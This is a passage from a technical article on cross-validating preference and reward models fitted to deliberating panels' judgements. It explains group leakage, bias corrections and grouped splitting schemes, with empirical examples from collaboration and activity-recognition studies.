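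Each statement was written from one group's opinions, so its text identifies the group as well as a label would. If an analyst split such data by person, the model could learn that four members rated a statement highly and predict that the fifth would too. The analyst could not tell how much of the agreement came from the statement's general appeal and how much was peculiar to the group, because no other group rated it. Bakker and colleagues recruited new participants for each session, including those in which people compared the finished models, so those comparisons do not have this problem.

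The leak is much smaller when many groups judge the same item and the model's only input is the item's text, because the model then has to make the same prediction for everyone. In the coin-flip example with eight groups, a per-person split leaves 32 judgements of the pair in training, only four of them from Ana's group. A model that predicts the majority choice among the 32 is right about Ana 57% of the time, compared with 74% for a model that can identify her group.

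Simulations in *When Does Survey-Aware Cross-Validation Matter?* (Karim and Hossain, 2026) support this. They used samples of 60 clusters with 60 people each, and models that predicted a yes-or-no outcome from eight facts about each person. When clusters differed in how common the outcome was, but the eight facts did not reflect those differences, random folds did not inflate the score. When the facts also varied by cluster, random folds gave a higher score than the model's true score on new clusters, and the gap grew as the clustering got stronger.

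They measured this strength by the intraclass correlation of the model's predictions. At about 0.1, the inflation was negligible. At 0.39, the area under the curve (the chance that the model ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case) was 0.011 too high, and at 0.62 it was 0.024 too high. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can fit complicated patterns, were the most affected of the three kinds of model they tried.

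An analyst with panel data can run the same check before choosing a split by fitting a simple model and measuring how much its predictions differ between groups. Karim and Hossain treat a value of 0.1 or more as a reason to insist on keeping clusters whole. They warn that a simple linear model may miss patterns that a more flexible one could use. A large language model fine-tuned on transcripts is far more flexible than any model in their simulations, so a low value from a linear model would be weak evidence that splitting groups is safe.

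### When cross-validation is unbiased

*Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (Rabinowicz and Rosset, 2020) gives a general account of when dependence biases a score. In cross-validation, the analyst tests the model on one fold of the data after training it on the rest. The score is meant to estimate how well the model will do on future cases, given the training data available when they arrive. The paper's first theorem is that cross-validation is unbiased if, for every fold, the fold and the rest of the data have the same joint distribution as the future cases and the training data available then. This condition requires the test cases to be related to the training data in the same way as the future cases will be.

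The theorem does not require the judgements to be independent. Rabinowicz and Rosset stress this because they think researchers often wrongly assume that correlation always rules out ordinary cross-validation. A random split is fair for a platform that fills in its participants' missing votes, as long as the votes are missing at random. A per-person split is close to right for predicting an extra member of a known group, but both splits are wrong for predicting the members of a new group.

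The theorem also holds for any model, so an analyst can check the condition by considering where future cases will come from, without knowing how the model works. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends deciding what will be new when the model is used before choosing a split. The next section discusses this advice.

### Correcting a biased score

If the condition fails, the analyst may still be able to calculate the bias and remove it. The second theorem shows how to do this for squared error and linear predictors, which are models, such as ordinary regression, whose predictions are weighted sums of the training judgements.

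The squared error of a prediction p for a judgement y is y² − 2yp + p². Rabinowicz and Rosset assume that a future judgement, taken on its own, has the same distribution as one in the data, and that the model's predictions do too. The averages of y² and p² are then the same in the test as in use. Only the average of yp can differ, because it depends on how closely the prediction and the judgement move together. The bias is therefore twice a difference between two covariances:

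w = (2/N) E[ tr(H_cv Cov(y, y)) − N h_te Cov(y_tr, y_te) ].

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| w | The amount to add to the cross-validated error to get the expected error in use |
| N | The total number of judgements |
| E | The average over the items and people that the data might have contained |
| y | The list of all N judgements |
| H_cv | A table of weights with N rows and N columns. Row k holds the weight that each judgement has in the prediction of judgement k. Judgement k and the others in its fold have zero weight |
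| Cov(y, y) | A table of the covariances between every two judgements |
| tr | The trace, or the sum of the entries on a table's diagonal. Here it multiplies each weight by the matching covariance and adds up the results |
| y_te, y_tr | A future judgement, and the training judgements available to predict it |
| h_te | The weights of the training judgements in the prediction of y_te |

The first term inside the brackets measures how much the training judgements help in the test, and the second measures how much they will help in use. If the two are equal, w is zero. For a new group, the second term is zero because its judgements are unrelated to the training data. The corrected estimate is then

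CV_c = CV + (2/N) tr(H_cv Cov(y, y)),

where CV is the ordinary cross-validated error.

In the ratings example, the covariance between Ana's rating and her group-mates' prediction is R, so the correction is 2R. With a rho of 0.3 and four group-mates, the correction raises the error from 0.81 to 1.19. An error of 1.19 is correct for a model that keeps applying some known group's adjustment to new groups. A model that drops the adjustment has an error of only 1. The correction overstates its error because the model's predictions are distributed differently in use than in the test.

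Even a model with no group adjustment usually needs a correction. In the simplest case, the model predicts a rating by averaging all the training ratings of the same item. Under a per-person split with eight groups of five, there are 32 such ratings, each with a weight of 1/32. Four of them come from Ana's group and have a covariance of rho with her rating. The sum of weight times covariance is 4 × rho/32 = rho/8, and w is twice that, or rho/4. With a rho of 0.3, the test understates the error by 0.075.

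This model doesn't estimate any group's effect. But each group's effect is part of the average, so the average is slightly closer to the ratings of people in those groups than to anyone else's. With G groups of equal size, w is 2 rho/G, which is only 0.006 for 100 groups when rho is 0.3. Karim and Hossain found no inflation in the comparable case partly because they had 60 clusters. Panels with eight or ten groups are less protected against inflation.

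The same thing happens with regression coefficients. Suppose several groups in a panel happened to turn against long replies during their discussions. A regression on reply length would then give length too negative a coefficient, and held-out members of those groups would seem to confirm it. Rabinowicz and Rosset make this point about generalised least squares, a form of regression that accounts for correlation but does not estimate group effects.

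In simulated data with eight large clusters, the true error for new clusters was 60.0. The corrected estimate averaged about 60.1, while ordinary cross-validation gave too low a figure. The corrected estimate can still be well off in a single dataset, because its standard deviation was about 12 with the true variances and 13 with estimated ones.

Leakage can also make the wrong model look best. In another test, Rabinowicz and Rosset predicted how much shoppers spent on each purchase, training on 100 customers and testing on 900 others. The best model for new customers used only the product category. Ordinary cross-validation ranked a larger model first, one that included facts such as the customer's age or occupation, while the corrected score ranked the category-only model first. But the bias doesn't always favour larger models. In their data on Californian house prices, it was smallest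 for the largest model.

### Choices and neural networks

Most preference models predict choices, and few are linear. *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models* (Yuval and Rosset, 2025) extends both results to any model and to the usual measures of error for yes-or-no outcomes. Let y be the actual choice and p the predicted choice, each coded as 1 for the first reply and 0 for the second. When the measure is the share of wrong predictions and the goal is to predict choices in a new group, the bias is the average covariance between 2p − 1 and y in the cross-validation.

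We can check this against the coin-flip example. The prediction p and Ana's choice y match with probability 0.7376, so both are 1 with probability 0.3688. If they were unrelated, this probability would be 0.25, so the covariance between p and y is 0.3688 − 0.25 = 0.1188, and the covariance between 2p − 1 and y is twice that, 0.2376. Adding this to the error rate in the test, 0.2624, gives 0.5, which is the error rate for a new group.

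With real data, the analyst has to estimate the covariance, and Yuval and Rosset suggest doing this by simulation. The analyst estimates how much groups vary, generates artificial judgements with new group effects of that size, refits the model to them, and records how closely its predictions follow the artificial judgements it was not trained on. After many repetitions, the average covariance gives the correction. Retraining a large reward model this many times would take a lot of computation, so they suggest either starting each round from the parameters already fitted or refitting only the network's last layer.

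Yuval and Rosset tried the last-layer method on a network that detects smiles in photographs, trained on about 2,000 pictures of 100 celebrities and tested on 900 other people. Over 200 repetitions, the correction removed most of the bias. They expect both shortcuts to correct too little, because a partly refitted network can't fit the artificial data as closely as one trained from scratch. In a separate simulation, ordinary cross-validation ranked three simpler models in the reverse of their true order, and the corrected scores ranked them correctly.

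For a deliberating panel, the main difficulty is specifying the covariance. The analyst needs a value of rho and must decide whether group effects apply to single items, all items or both. If the analyst allows only for effects on all items, any leakage through single items will still affect the score. Both methods also assume that future judgements come from the same population as the panel's, so neither can correct for a panel of unusually interested volunteers.

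Holding out whole groups avoids having to specify the covariance. If groups are independent, a held-out group's judgements are uncorrelated with the training data, whatever the value of rho and however the model works.

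## How should the data be split so that whole groups are held out?

The analyst has to decide first what the model will predict in use, because the right split depends on it. If the model only has to fill gaps in known participants' answers, testing it on held-out groups underestimates its performance at that task.

### Matching the split to the future use

| What the model will predict | Example | Split |
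|---|---|---|
| A missing judgement by a known person on a known item | A platform fills in votes that participants did not cast | Random split |
| A known person's later judgement | An organiser predicts how last year's participants would answer now | Train on earlier judgements, test on later ones |
| New items for the same groups | A standing panel receives a fresh set of proposals | Hold out whole items |
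| A new member of a known group | One member missed the final survey | Per-person split |
| A new group judging known items | An organiser repeats the same questions with more groups | Leave-one-group-out or grouped cross-validation |
| A new group judging new items | A company trains an assistant for the general public | Hold out groups and items together |
| A new event or population | A company applies American results in India | Hold out whole events, or test on another panel |

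In each row, the test cases relate to the training data in the same way as future cases will, a condition that Rabinowicz and Rosset proved sufficient. Most reward models belong in the sixth row, because neither their users nor their users' prompts appear in the panel's data.

### The dispute over holding people out

Medical researchers have argued about this choice. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) looked at models that diagnose disease from phone and wearable sensors. Each patient supplies many recordings, which researchers often split at random.

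In their example of what can go wrong, two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Speed is a poor guide to the disease here, and a model tested on a person absent from its training data is right about half the time. With ten recordings per person and a random split, the model is always right, because each person's speed identifies them and their diagnosis is already in the training data.

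Real data showed the same pattern. Saeb and colleagues trained a model to recognise six activities, such as walking and sitting, from phone recordings of up to 30 people. When they split the recordings at random, the error was about 2% even with only two people in the data. When they held out whole people, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with 30. They also simulated patients so that they could measure the true error on new patients, and holding out whole people gave a much closer estimate of it than splitting at random. Of 62 published studies they reviewed, 28 had split recordings at random.

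Max Little, one of the paper's reviewers, disagreed publicly. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017) includes his objections, a second reviewer's view and a reply. Little describes a model of the data in which each person's recordings cluster around that person's typical values but are otherwise independent. Under this model, a random split gives the training and test sets the same distribution, whereas holding out a person gives them different distributions, so the trained model lacks part of the pattern it needs and scores too low.

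Little's reasoning is sound if future recordings come from the same people. But if the model will be used on new patients, their clusters will be missing from the training data, just as they are in the test. The mismatch is then part of what the test should measure. Gaël Varoquaux, the second reviewer, takes this view and writes that the intended use should determine the split. Saeb and colleagues add in their reply that, in a small study with a random split, a model could "diagnose" Parkinson's disease from the length of people's noses. They also point out that a random split is wrong even for predicting a known patient's future, because it lets the model use later recordings to predict earlier ones.

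Little also says that changing the split can reveal a shortcut but cannot stop the model from using it, and suggests running both splits and comparing the scores. Both points apply to panels. If a preference model scores 70% under a per-person split and 60% with whole groups held out, it is probably using something specific to the groups, and the analyst can look for it in the inputs. If the scores are close, either the group effects are small or the model cannot distinguish the groups.

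### Evidence about others, or the panel's own authority

Sometimes the target is unclear because nobody has said what the panel's judgements are for. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for the people whose judgements train a language model. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way to train a language model with a reward model.) In the first, which Coyne calls extension, people try to answer as the designers would. In the second, their answers are evidence about either a fact or what the wider community prefers. In the third, they have authority to decide, like a "mini-legislature", because they represent the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

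Coyne discusses how to choose, instruct and check these people, but their role also determines how to test the model. If their judgements are evidence about the public's preferences, the model should predict the judgements of people outside the panel, so the analyst needs to hold out whole groups. If the panel has authority, its own decisions are the standard. The model has to predict what this panel would decide on questions it never reached, so the analyst should hold out items and can keep every group in training.

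For the remaining roles, models need to be tested against something other than held-out judgements. A model of the designers' views needs to be compared with the designers' own answers, and a model of facts, such as safe doses of a medicine, with the facts. If a group agrees on a wrong dose, a model that predicts the group's judgement perfectly will be wrong too.

In Coyne's scheme, whether a model should take a stance on a political controversy is a question for authority, while whether a phrase is offensive calls for evidence about community standards. A panel that judged both kinds of question would need two tests, one with held-out items for the authority questions and one with held-out groups for the evidence questions.

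Coyne also warns of "misattribution", where a developer's public account of the process doesn't match its design. A company might defend its model as an expression of the panel's authority, test it only on groups that were in the training data, and then advertise it as reflecting what the public wants. The test doesn't support that last claim, which is about people outside the panel.

### The grouped procedures

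In the running example of 8 groups of 5 people and 20 pairs of replies, leave-one-group-out fits a fresh model to 700 judgements in each of eight rounds. In each round, the analyst counts how many of the held-out group's 100 judgements the model predicts correctly. Suppose the eight counts are 66, 58, 71, 62, 49, 68, 64 and 58. The total is 496 out of 800, so the accuracy is 62%. Reporting the individual counts as well shows that the model tested on group 5 did no better than a coin flip. The 62% describes the fitting method, not any one of the eight models. The model put into use is normally a ninth, fitted to all 800 judgements.

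Grouped cross-validation puts several groups in each fold, which saves time when there are many groups. With four folds, the example needs four fits instead of eight. When group sizes differ, scikit-learn's standard function distributes the groups to balance the number of rows per fold. If the analyst turns on shuffling, it balances the number of groups per fold instead, regardless of their sizes.

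Another option is to hold out every pair of groups in turn. Eight groups form 28 pairs, so the analyst fits the model 28 times, and each group appears in seven of the test sets. With more groups, using every pair soon becomes impractical, and the analyst can use a random sample of pairs instead.

Stratified grouped splitting also keeps each group in a single fold, but aims for a similar mix of outcomes in every fold. The scikit-learn version starts with the groups whose outcomes are most lopsided and places each group in the fold where it best evens out the mix. It never revisits a placement, so it can miss a perfectly balanced arrangement. The manual recommends ordinary grouped folds when the groups have similar mixes of outcomes.

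When people choose between two replies, balancing the folds by how often they chose the first reply achieves little, because the order of the replies is arbitrary. An analyst with groups from the United States and India would do better to balance the folds by country. But balancing makes the folds more alike, so the spread of their scores understates the real uncertainty.

Nested grouped cross-validation is for models with settings, such as how strongly to penalise large weights, that the analyst chooses by trying several values. If the analyst picks the setting with the best leave-one-group-out score and reports that score, it is too high, because the setting came out best partly by luck. Nesting separates the choice from the test. With group 3 set aside, the analyst runs leave-one-group-out on the other seven groups for each setting, picks the best setting, refits the model to all seven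 groups and tests it once on group 3.

The number of fits is

K_o × (K_i × L + 1),

where K_o is the number of outer folds, K_i the number of inner folds and L the number of settings. Eight outer folds, seven inner folds and ten settings require 8 × 71 = 568 fits. For expensive neural networks, *Model validation in machine learning* accepts a single division instead, with some groups for training, others for choosing settings and the rest for one final test.

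The inner folds, which are used to choose the model's settings, also need to keep groups whole. If the analyst splits the inner data by row, the chosen settings will tend to be those that best exploit the judgements of group-mates. Shared discussion still won't inflate the outer score, but the model will be worse than it could have been.

### What has to stay with a group

Members' judgements from before the discussion belong on the same side of the split as their final judgements, partly because the same people gave them and partly because they carry information about the rest of the group. At the AmericaSpeaks budget tables, the prior opinions of a person's tablemates predicted which way that person moved. If the model will receive a new group's opening survey once deployed, the analyst can give it the held-out group's survey as an input, but shouldn't train on that group's answers.

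Texts that a group wrote, or that a language model drafted from its members' opinions, also need to be on the same side of the split as the group. This is more complicated when groups judge one another's texts, as the experts who drafted policies together did. Suppose each of eight groups writes one statement and all 40 people rate all eight statements, giving 320 ratings. To hold out group 3, the analyst removes its members' 40 ratings and the 35 ratings that other people gave its statement, which leaves 245 for training. If those 35 ratings stayed in, the model would train on reactions to a statement that expresses group 3's opinions. It would not have such ratings for a new group, because nobody will have rated that group's statement when the model first has to predict how people will rate it.

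The same applies to anything made from a group's data, such as a translation, a paraphrase or a summary. *Model validation in machine learning* recommends tracing every derived record back to its source and keeping the two in the same split.

### Reshuffled groups and plenary sessions

Many organisers reshuffle people between rounds so that they hear more views. Each person then belongs to several groups, and holding out one group leaves its members' other discussion partners in the training data. To avoid this, the analyst links every two people who ever shared a group and puts everyone who is connected, directly or through others, on the same side of the split.

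If 40 people in eight groups are reshuffled at random into eight new groups for a second round, the chance that the panel still falls into two or more unconnected parts is about 1 in 10,000. The whole panel therefore almost certainly becomes one unit that can't be split, and the test set has to come from another panel.

An organiser can prevent this by reshuffling within blocks. If groups 1 and 2 exchange members only with each other, and likewise groups 3 and 4, 5 and 6, and 7 and 8, the panel has four units of ten people. The analyst can then hold out each unit in turn, training on 600 judgements and testing on 200. Another solution is to collect judgements before the reshuffle, when members of different groups have not yet talked to each other. The analyst can then use those judgements alone and split them by first-round group.

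If the event is already over, a compromise is to hold out one second-round group and drop everyone who shared a first-round group with any of its members. If the five members came from five different first-round groups, this removes 20 more people and leaves 15 for training. Some indirect influence may remain, since a person in training could have talked to someone who also talked to a member of the test group. This influence is probably weaker than direct influence.

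A plenary session links every group on the panel. At the wearables event, for example, everyone heard the same experts between the small-group discussions. Suppose an expert's answer shifts all ratings of an item by an amount p, which varies across events with variance v. The training groups share this shift with the held-out group, so a model that learns item averages also learns p and appears to predict it correctly. At another event, the shift would be some other amount, p′. The average of (p′ − p)² is 2v, so leave-one-group-out understates the squared error at a new event by 2v.

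The analyst cannot estimate v from one event, because everyone there had the same shift. The score is still valid for another group at the same event. To measure how well the model predicts groups at other events, the analyst needs data from at least one other event.

### Steps that learn from the data

In each round, the analyst has to repeat every step that depends on the data, using only the training groups. This includes less obvious steps, such as deciding when to stop training.

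*Model validation in machine learning* shows how much a single step can matter, using a constructed dataset of 60 cases with random labels and 10,000 variables that are pure noise. No model can do better than chance on these data. Choosing the most promising variables from all 60 cases before cross-validation gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while choosing them again in each round from the training cases alone gives 51.7%.

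Teams working with deliberating panels can most easily overlook the step that turns the discussion into a written policy. A team might ask a language model to distil principles from all the transcripts, then have the preference model judge replies by those principles. Coyne mentions a related method, Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model extracts the principles from people's judgements. In either case, the held-out group's data has shaped the text that the model uses to predict that group's judgements. The team therefore has to produce a new policy in each round, using only the other seven groups' data.

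This is impossible if people wrote the policy after reading everything, because they cannot forget one group and start again. In their reply, Saeb and colleagues raise a similar problem with developers who have already looked at the test data. They recommend isolating the test set from the start or running a preregistered replication. For a panel, isolating the test set means choosing the test groups before anyone reads the transcripts.

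An analyst can check the procedure by running every step on artificial judgements like those in the earlier coin-flip example. Over many repetitions, leave-one-group-out should give an average accuracy of 50%, and a higher average indicates a leak. The more common check, shuffling the real judgements across all rows, finds errors such as using all the data to choose variables, but it misses leakage between group-mates because shuffling destroys the opinions they share.

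### Holding out groups and items together

To test a preference model on new groups and new items together, the analyst has to hold out both. Researchers who predict how two things will interact, such as a drug and a protein, face the same problem. *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) distinguishes four cases, according to whether each member of the pair appears in the training data. It warns that a recommender system that works well for new users may work poorly for new items.

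*Oxytrees* (2025) describes a way to obtain all four scores. The analyst sets aside some rows and columns of the data table, then some individual entries from the rest. In the running example, setting aside 2 groups and 5 pairs leaves 450 judgements from 6 groups on 15 pairs. Holding out 50 of these at random leaves 400 for training and gives four test sets.

| Test judgements | Known pairs | New pairs |
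|---|---|---|
| Known groups | 50 | 150 |
| New groups | 150 | 50 |

Four folds of groups and four folds of pairs give 16 combinations, so after 16 rounds every judgement has been in the bottom-right cell once. Related items need to stay together here too, so pairs that contain replies to the same prompt belong in the same fold.

Differences between the cells show what the model relies on. If the model does better on known groups than on new ones in the right-hand column, it must be using personal habits or group effects that apply to all items, because group effects on single items cannot help with new pairs. A gap only in the left-hand column suggests that the model is using group effects on single items.

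*Generalized vec trick for fast learning of pairwise kernel models* (2020) follows earlier recommendations by always reporting all four scores. The overall average can mislead if the test data have a different mix of cases from the intended use. *SPRINT*, a paper on predicting which human proteins interact, describes such a mismatch that Park and Marcotte had found. In nearly all the test pairs in earlier studies, both proteins were also in the training data. This was true of only 19.2% of the pairs in a large database of human protein pairs, and the prediction methods did much worse on the rest.

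The drawback is less training data, with 400 or 450 judgements instead of the 700 available under leave-one-group-out. A panel with 8 groups and 20 pairs may be too small to give a useful score for the bottom-right cell.

### Objections to grouped scores

Grouped scores can be too low because the model in each round has fewer groups to learn from than the final model will have. We can calculate the size of this effect for a model that predicts a rating by averaging the training ratings of the same item. Suppose, as before, that ratings have a variance of 1 around the true item averages and that each group has n members. The average rating in one group then has a variance of rho + (1 − rho)/n. With m groups in training, the expected squared error for a member of a new group is

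1 + (rho + (1 − rho)/n)/m.

For groups of five and a rho of 0.3, this gives:

| Groups in training | Squared error for a new group |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.440 |
| 2 | 1.220 |
| 4 | 1.110 |
| 6 | 1.073 |
| 7 | 1.063 |
| 8 | 1.055 |

The final model, trained on all eight groups, has an error of 1.055. Leave-one-group-out would estimate it at 1.063, which is 0.008 too high. A per-person split with five folds would estimate it at 0.984, which is 0.071 too low. In this case, holding out whole groups misses the true error by about a ninth as much as splitting by person. With only two folds of whole groups, the estimate would be much further above the true error, because each model would train on only four groups.

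Flexible models may need many more groups than this simple average does. To check, the analyst can plot a learning curve by training on one group, then two, and so on up to seven, and testing each model on a group outside its training data. If the score has levelled off by six or seven groups, an eighth would probably add little. If it is still rising, the final model is likely to do better than the grouped score suggests, and recruiting more groups should help too. In the activity data, for example, the error on held-out people with two folds fell from 27% to 9% as the number of people rose from 2 to 30.

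Removing a group can also lower scores by shifting the training average away from that group. With G groups of equal size, the shift is 1/(G − 1) times the group's distance from the overall average, or one seventh of that distance for eight groups. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, studied this effect when leaving out individual cases. On random data, where the area under the curve should be 0.5, a simple regression model scored 0.23 on average. The effect was smaller with larger test sets and for models that had found a real pattern. In four published medical analyses, correcting it raised the area under the curve by 0.005 to 0.021.

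Suppose eight groups each choose between the same two replies by coin flip, and every member adopts the group's choice. For each group, the model predicts the choice made by most of the other seven. If the groups split four to four, removing any one leaves a four-to-three majority for the opposite choice, so the model is wrong about all eight. If they split five to three, it is right about the five. Averaged over all possible coin flips, its accuracy is exactly 50%, as it should be for random choices.

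The score would therefore be badly wrong if the analyst kept only pairs that had divided the panel evenly. Choosing contested pairs separately in each round, from the training groups alone, avoids this error. Austin and colleagues' remedy is to remove a few training cases with the opposite outcome so that the training average stays the same in every round. Calculating the area under the curve separately for each held-out group also helps, because the shift in the overall average is then the same for every prediction being compared, but it doesn't remove the shifts in the averages of individual items.

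When groups differ in size, overall accuracy depends on whether judgements or groups are weighted equally. Suppose the model correctly predicts 80% of judgements in one group of 12 members and 60% in each of seven groups of 4. Weighting judgements equally gives 66%, and weighting groups equally gives 62.5%. According to *Model validation in machine learning*, the first figure estimates accuracy for a random judgement from new groups with a similar mix of sizes, and the second estimates accuracy in a typical new group. The analyst should choose between them before seeing the results, or report both.

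Little also objects that leaving out one person at a time gives unstable scores, and Varoquaux advises test sets of 10% to 20% of the data. Holding out one group in eight gives a test set of 12.5%, which is within that range. With a hundred groups, holding out one gives only 1%, so grouped ten-fold cross-validation would be a better choice. In either case, the number of groups limits the precision of the score, as a later section discusses.

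Holding out whole groups does not reveal a problem if all the groups are unrepresentative in the same way. Little gives the example of a study in which every healthy participant is younger than every patient. A model could then detect age instead of disease, and holding out whole people would not expose the error. Similarly, if everyone on a panel volunteered because AI interests them, the held-out groups are as unusual as the training groups.

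A partial answer is to hold out something larger than a group. With data from the November 2025 forum on AI agents, an analyst could train on the American groups and test on the Indian ones, then do the reverse. This gives only two trials, however many people took part. *Model validation in machine learning* makes the same point about hospitals, where 10,000 images from three centres provide only three tests of how a model transfers to a new one. It recommends reporting each result separately. Both countries' groups also consist only of people who agreed to attend, so predicting the preferences of people who would decline requires data from outside the forum.

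## How far do scores fall in practice when whole groups are held out?

Some scores barely change when researchers hold out whole groups, while others fall to chance level or below. None of the results below comes from a preference model fitted to a deliberating panel's judgements. The nearest cases are models that estimate how well a group of students is working together. Larger datasets exist, but their "groups" are courses, schools or individual people rather than sets of people who held a discussion.

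### Students working in groups

For *EFAR-MMLA*, Chejara, Prieto and colleagues (2021) recorded ten students from one biology class in two sessions. Two groups answered questions about cell respiration in one session, and three groups discussed the ethics of growing genetically modified crops in the other. The researchers divided the recordings into 325 half-minute windows and rated the group's collaboration in each window on a scale from −14 to +14. They then trained models to predict these ratings from the audio and from a log of what the students typed in a shared document.

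They measured error as the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and rating, so lower is better. Always predicting 0, the middle of the scale, gives an error of 7.00. The two human raters differed from each other by 2.06. The table shows the errors of a random forest with different inputs.

| Inputs | Repeated random split | Cross-validation with random folds | Leave-one-group-out |
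|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of speaking and typing | 4.62 | 5.11 | 6.21 |
| Sound of the voices | 4.61 | 4.63 | 5.85 |
| Word counts from the transcript | 4.96 | 4.87 | 5.28 |
| All of these | 4.50 | 4.65 | 5.79 |

With the amount of speaking and typing as inputs, the model beats a constant prediction of 0 by 2.38 points under the repeated random split and by 0.79 when a whole group is held out, so about two-thirds of its apparent advantage disappears. The remaining third may still overstate the model's skill, because always predicting the average training rating could also beat a prediction of 0.

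Word counts give the worst score under the repeated random split and the best score on held-out groups, so an analyst who relied on the random split would have chosen the wrong inputs. The pattern extended beyond random forests. Across the five kinds of model that Chejara and colleagues tried, holding out whole groups raised the error by 0.80 to 1.59 with speaking and typing as inputs, but by only 0.09 to 0.41 with word counts.

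The researchers traced part of the poor results on held-out groups to one group that talked and typed a lot, but mostly off topic. Raters gave it low scores, which a model could not predict from the amount of activity alone. This part of the drop in model performance comes from a real difference between groups, which would also arise when a model is in use.

The paper's general advice describes groups by characteristics such as ethnicity or school performance. In the biology class, however, the held-out groups appear to be the five discussion groups, which makes the class the closest match to a deliberating panel, though it differs in two ways.

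The first caveat is that the related records are successive moments in one group's conversation, which the researchers rated from outside, whereas in a panel they are private judgements by different members. The second is that the same students took part in both sessions in new combinations, so when the researchers held out a group, its members could still appear in the training data from the other session. Under the rule for reshuffled panels, this class could well count as a single unit. The error might be higher still for a group whose members don't appear in the training data at all.

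Few researchers in this field had tested for the problem. Chejara and colleagues reviewed 13 earlier studies and found that ten had tested their models only at the level of individual records.

### New tasks, schools and curricula

Two later studies held out more than a group. Chejara, Kasepalu and colleagues (*How well do collaboration quality estimation models generalize across authentic school contexts?*, 2023) collected audio, video and typing logs from 27 student groups in two Estonian schools. They trained random forests to classify collaboration quality and measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy for each class. Guessing scores about 50% on this measure.

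With ten random folds within the same setting, the model that used all three kinds of data reached 82% accuracy, close to the human coders' 87%. Its accuracy fell to 58% on discussion tasks missing from the training data, and to 42.5% on new writing tasks. The researchers suggest that students talk less when they write together, which gives the model little information to use.

When tested at a new school, the model that used all three kinds of data fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The paper reports a 25-point fall, from 82% to 57%, but the 57% comes from a different model that used only audio.

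These falls are larger than the effect of holding out a group alone, because each new task also brought a new assignment and often a new subject or teacher. The second school's recordings also had poorer sound because its students had no headsets. The study has no test that holds out single groups within a task, so we can't tell how much of the 24-point fall on discussion tasks comes from the groups.

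Chandler, Raju and colleagues, in *Improving the Generalizability of Models of Collaborative Discourse*, come closer to separating leakage from the effects of new material and new classes. They trained language models to label students' remarks, using transcripts from a middle-school unit on programming sensors. When they cross-validated within that unit, they kept each recorded session in one fold, so any further fall in scores on other units reflects those effects more than a leak between remarks from the same session.

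The table gives the area under the curve for one label, which marks whether a remark shows commitment to the group's shared work. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The second model was also trained on extra examples in which the researchers replaced some words with similar ones, such as "detectors" for "sensors".

| Model | New sessions, same unit | Unit on moderating online games | Unit on self-driving cars |
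|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Training with replaced words | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The standard model had learned to rely on words from the sensor lessons, such as "navigator" and "download". To predict another label, whether a remark is respectful, it relied on more general words, and its score fell only from 0.81 to 0.77 and 0.78.

Grouped cross-validation within the sensor unit would have favoured the standard model, which does worse everywhere else. The same problem could arise with a panel: if every group at one forum discusses shopping agents, holding out groups cannot show that a preference model depends on the vocabulary of shopping. Detecting that dependence requires testing the model on new items or on data from another event.

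### Courses, schools and exam boards

*Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) compares the two kinds of split on public datasets about students. Ma and Zhang averaged the results of 100 random splits, each with a fifth of the data as the test set, and then held out one course, topic, school or exam board at a time. Some of these students may have influenced one another, but the datasets do not record who talked to whom.

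The scores below are R² values for an ordinary linear model. R² is the share of variance that the predictions explain. A score of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average, and a negative score means it does worse. The researchers could not run the grouped test on a seventh dataset because it had no group information.

| What the model predicts | Records | Groups | Random split | Whole groups held out |
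|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing an online course | 32,593 | 22 course cohorts | 0.471 | 0.410 |
| Graduating or dropping out | 3,630 | 17 degree courses | 0.651 | 0.527 |
| Engagement in class | 480 | 12 topics | 0.614 | 0.484 |
| Entrance exam result | 666 | 3 exam boards | 0.438 | −0.060 |
| Final school grade | 649 | 2 schools | 0.242 | −0.097 |
| University course grade | 145 | 9 courses | 0.041 | −8.79 |

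On the first three datasets, most of the score remains when whole groups are held out. On the last three, the linear model's predictions for new groups are worse than having no model. For the entrance exam, much of this failure comes from using a linear model, since gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, still reached 0.351 on exam boards outside its training data. No model the researchers tried scored above 0.018 on a new school.

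More flexible models did not help with course grades either. A random forest raised the score under random splits from 0.04 to 0.52, but it scored −13.0 on new courses. A researcher who used only random splits would have reported a large improvement.

When Ma and Zhang first held out topics in the engagement data, the linear model scored −2.03 because its inputs included a column for each topic. The column for a held-out topic has one value in every training row and another in every test row, so the model cannot learn a sensible weight for it. Without those columns, the model scored 0.484.

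The researchers removed the columns from the random splits too, so that both scores describe the same model. An analyst with panel data needs to remove group labels from both splits in the same way. Otherwise the difference between the scores reflects both the change of split and the change of inputs.

### Repeated records of one person

Comparisons are cleaner in research on recognising activities from phone sensors, but each group there is one person. Pebrianto (2026), in *A Group-Aware Comparative Study of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Methods*, trained the same neural network on the same data under both splits, with five folds for each. The score was macro-F1, an average over activities that is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms.

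On a dataset of 30 people and six activities, the score fell from 0.967 under the random split to 0.935 when no one appeared in both the training and test data. On another dataset, with 89 people and 18 activities, it fell from 0.894 to 0.801. The amount of training data was about the same under both splits, so it explains little of the difference.

A random split can raise the model's score here because people differ in how they move and because neighbouring windows of one recording are nearly identical. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2023) lists 18 studies that combined short windows with random splits, and argues that researchers often notice only the differences between people. In one of these studies, on detecting when someone is eating, accuracy was 94.4% with random folds and 89% with whole people held out. The windows in that study did not overlap, but eating lasts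 long enough for consecutive windows to look alike.

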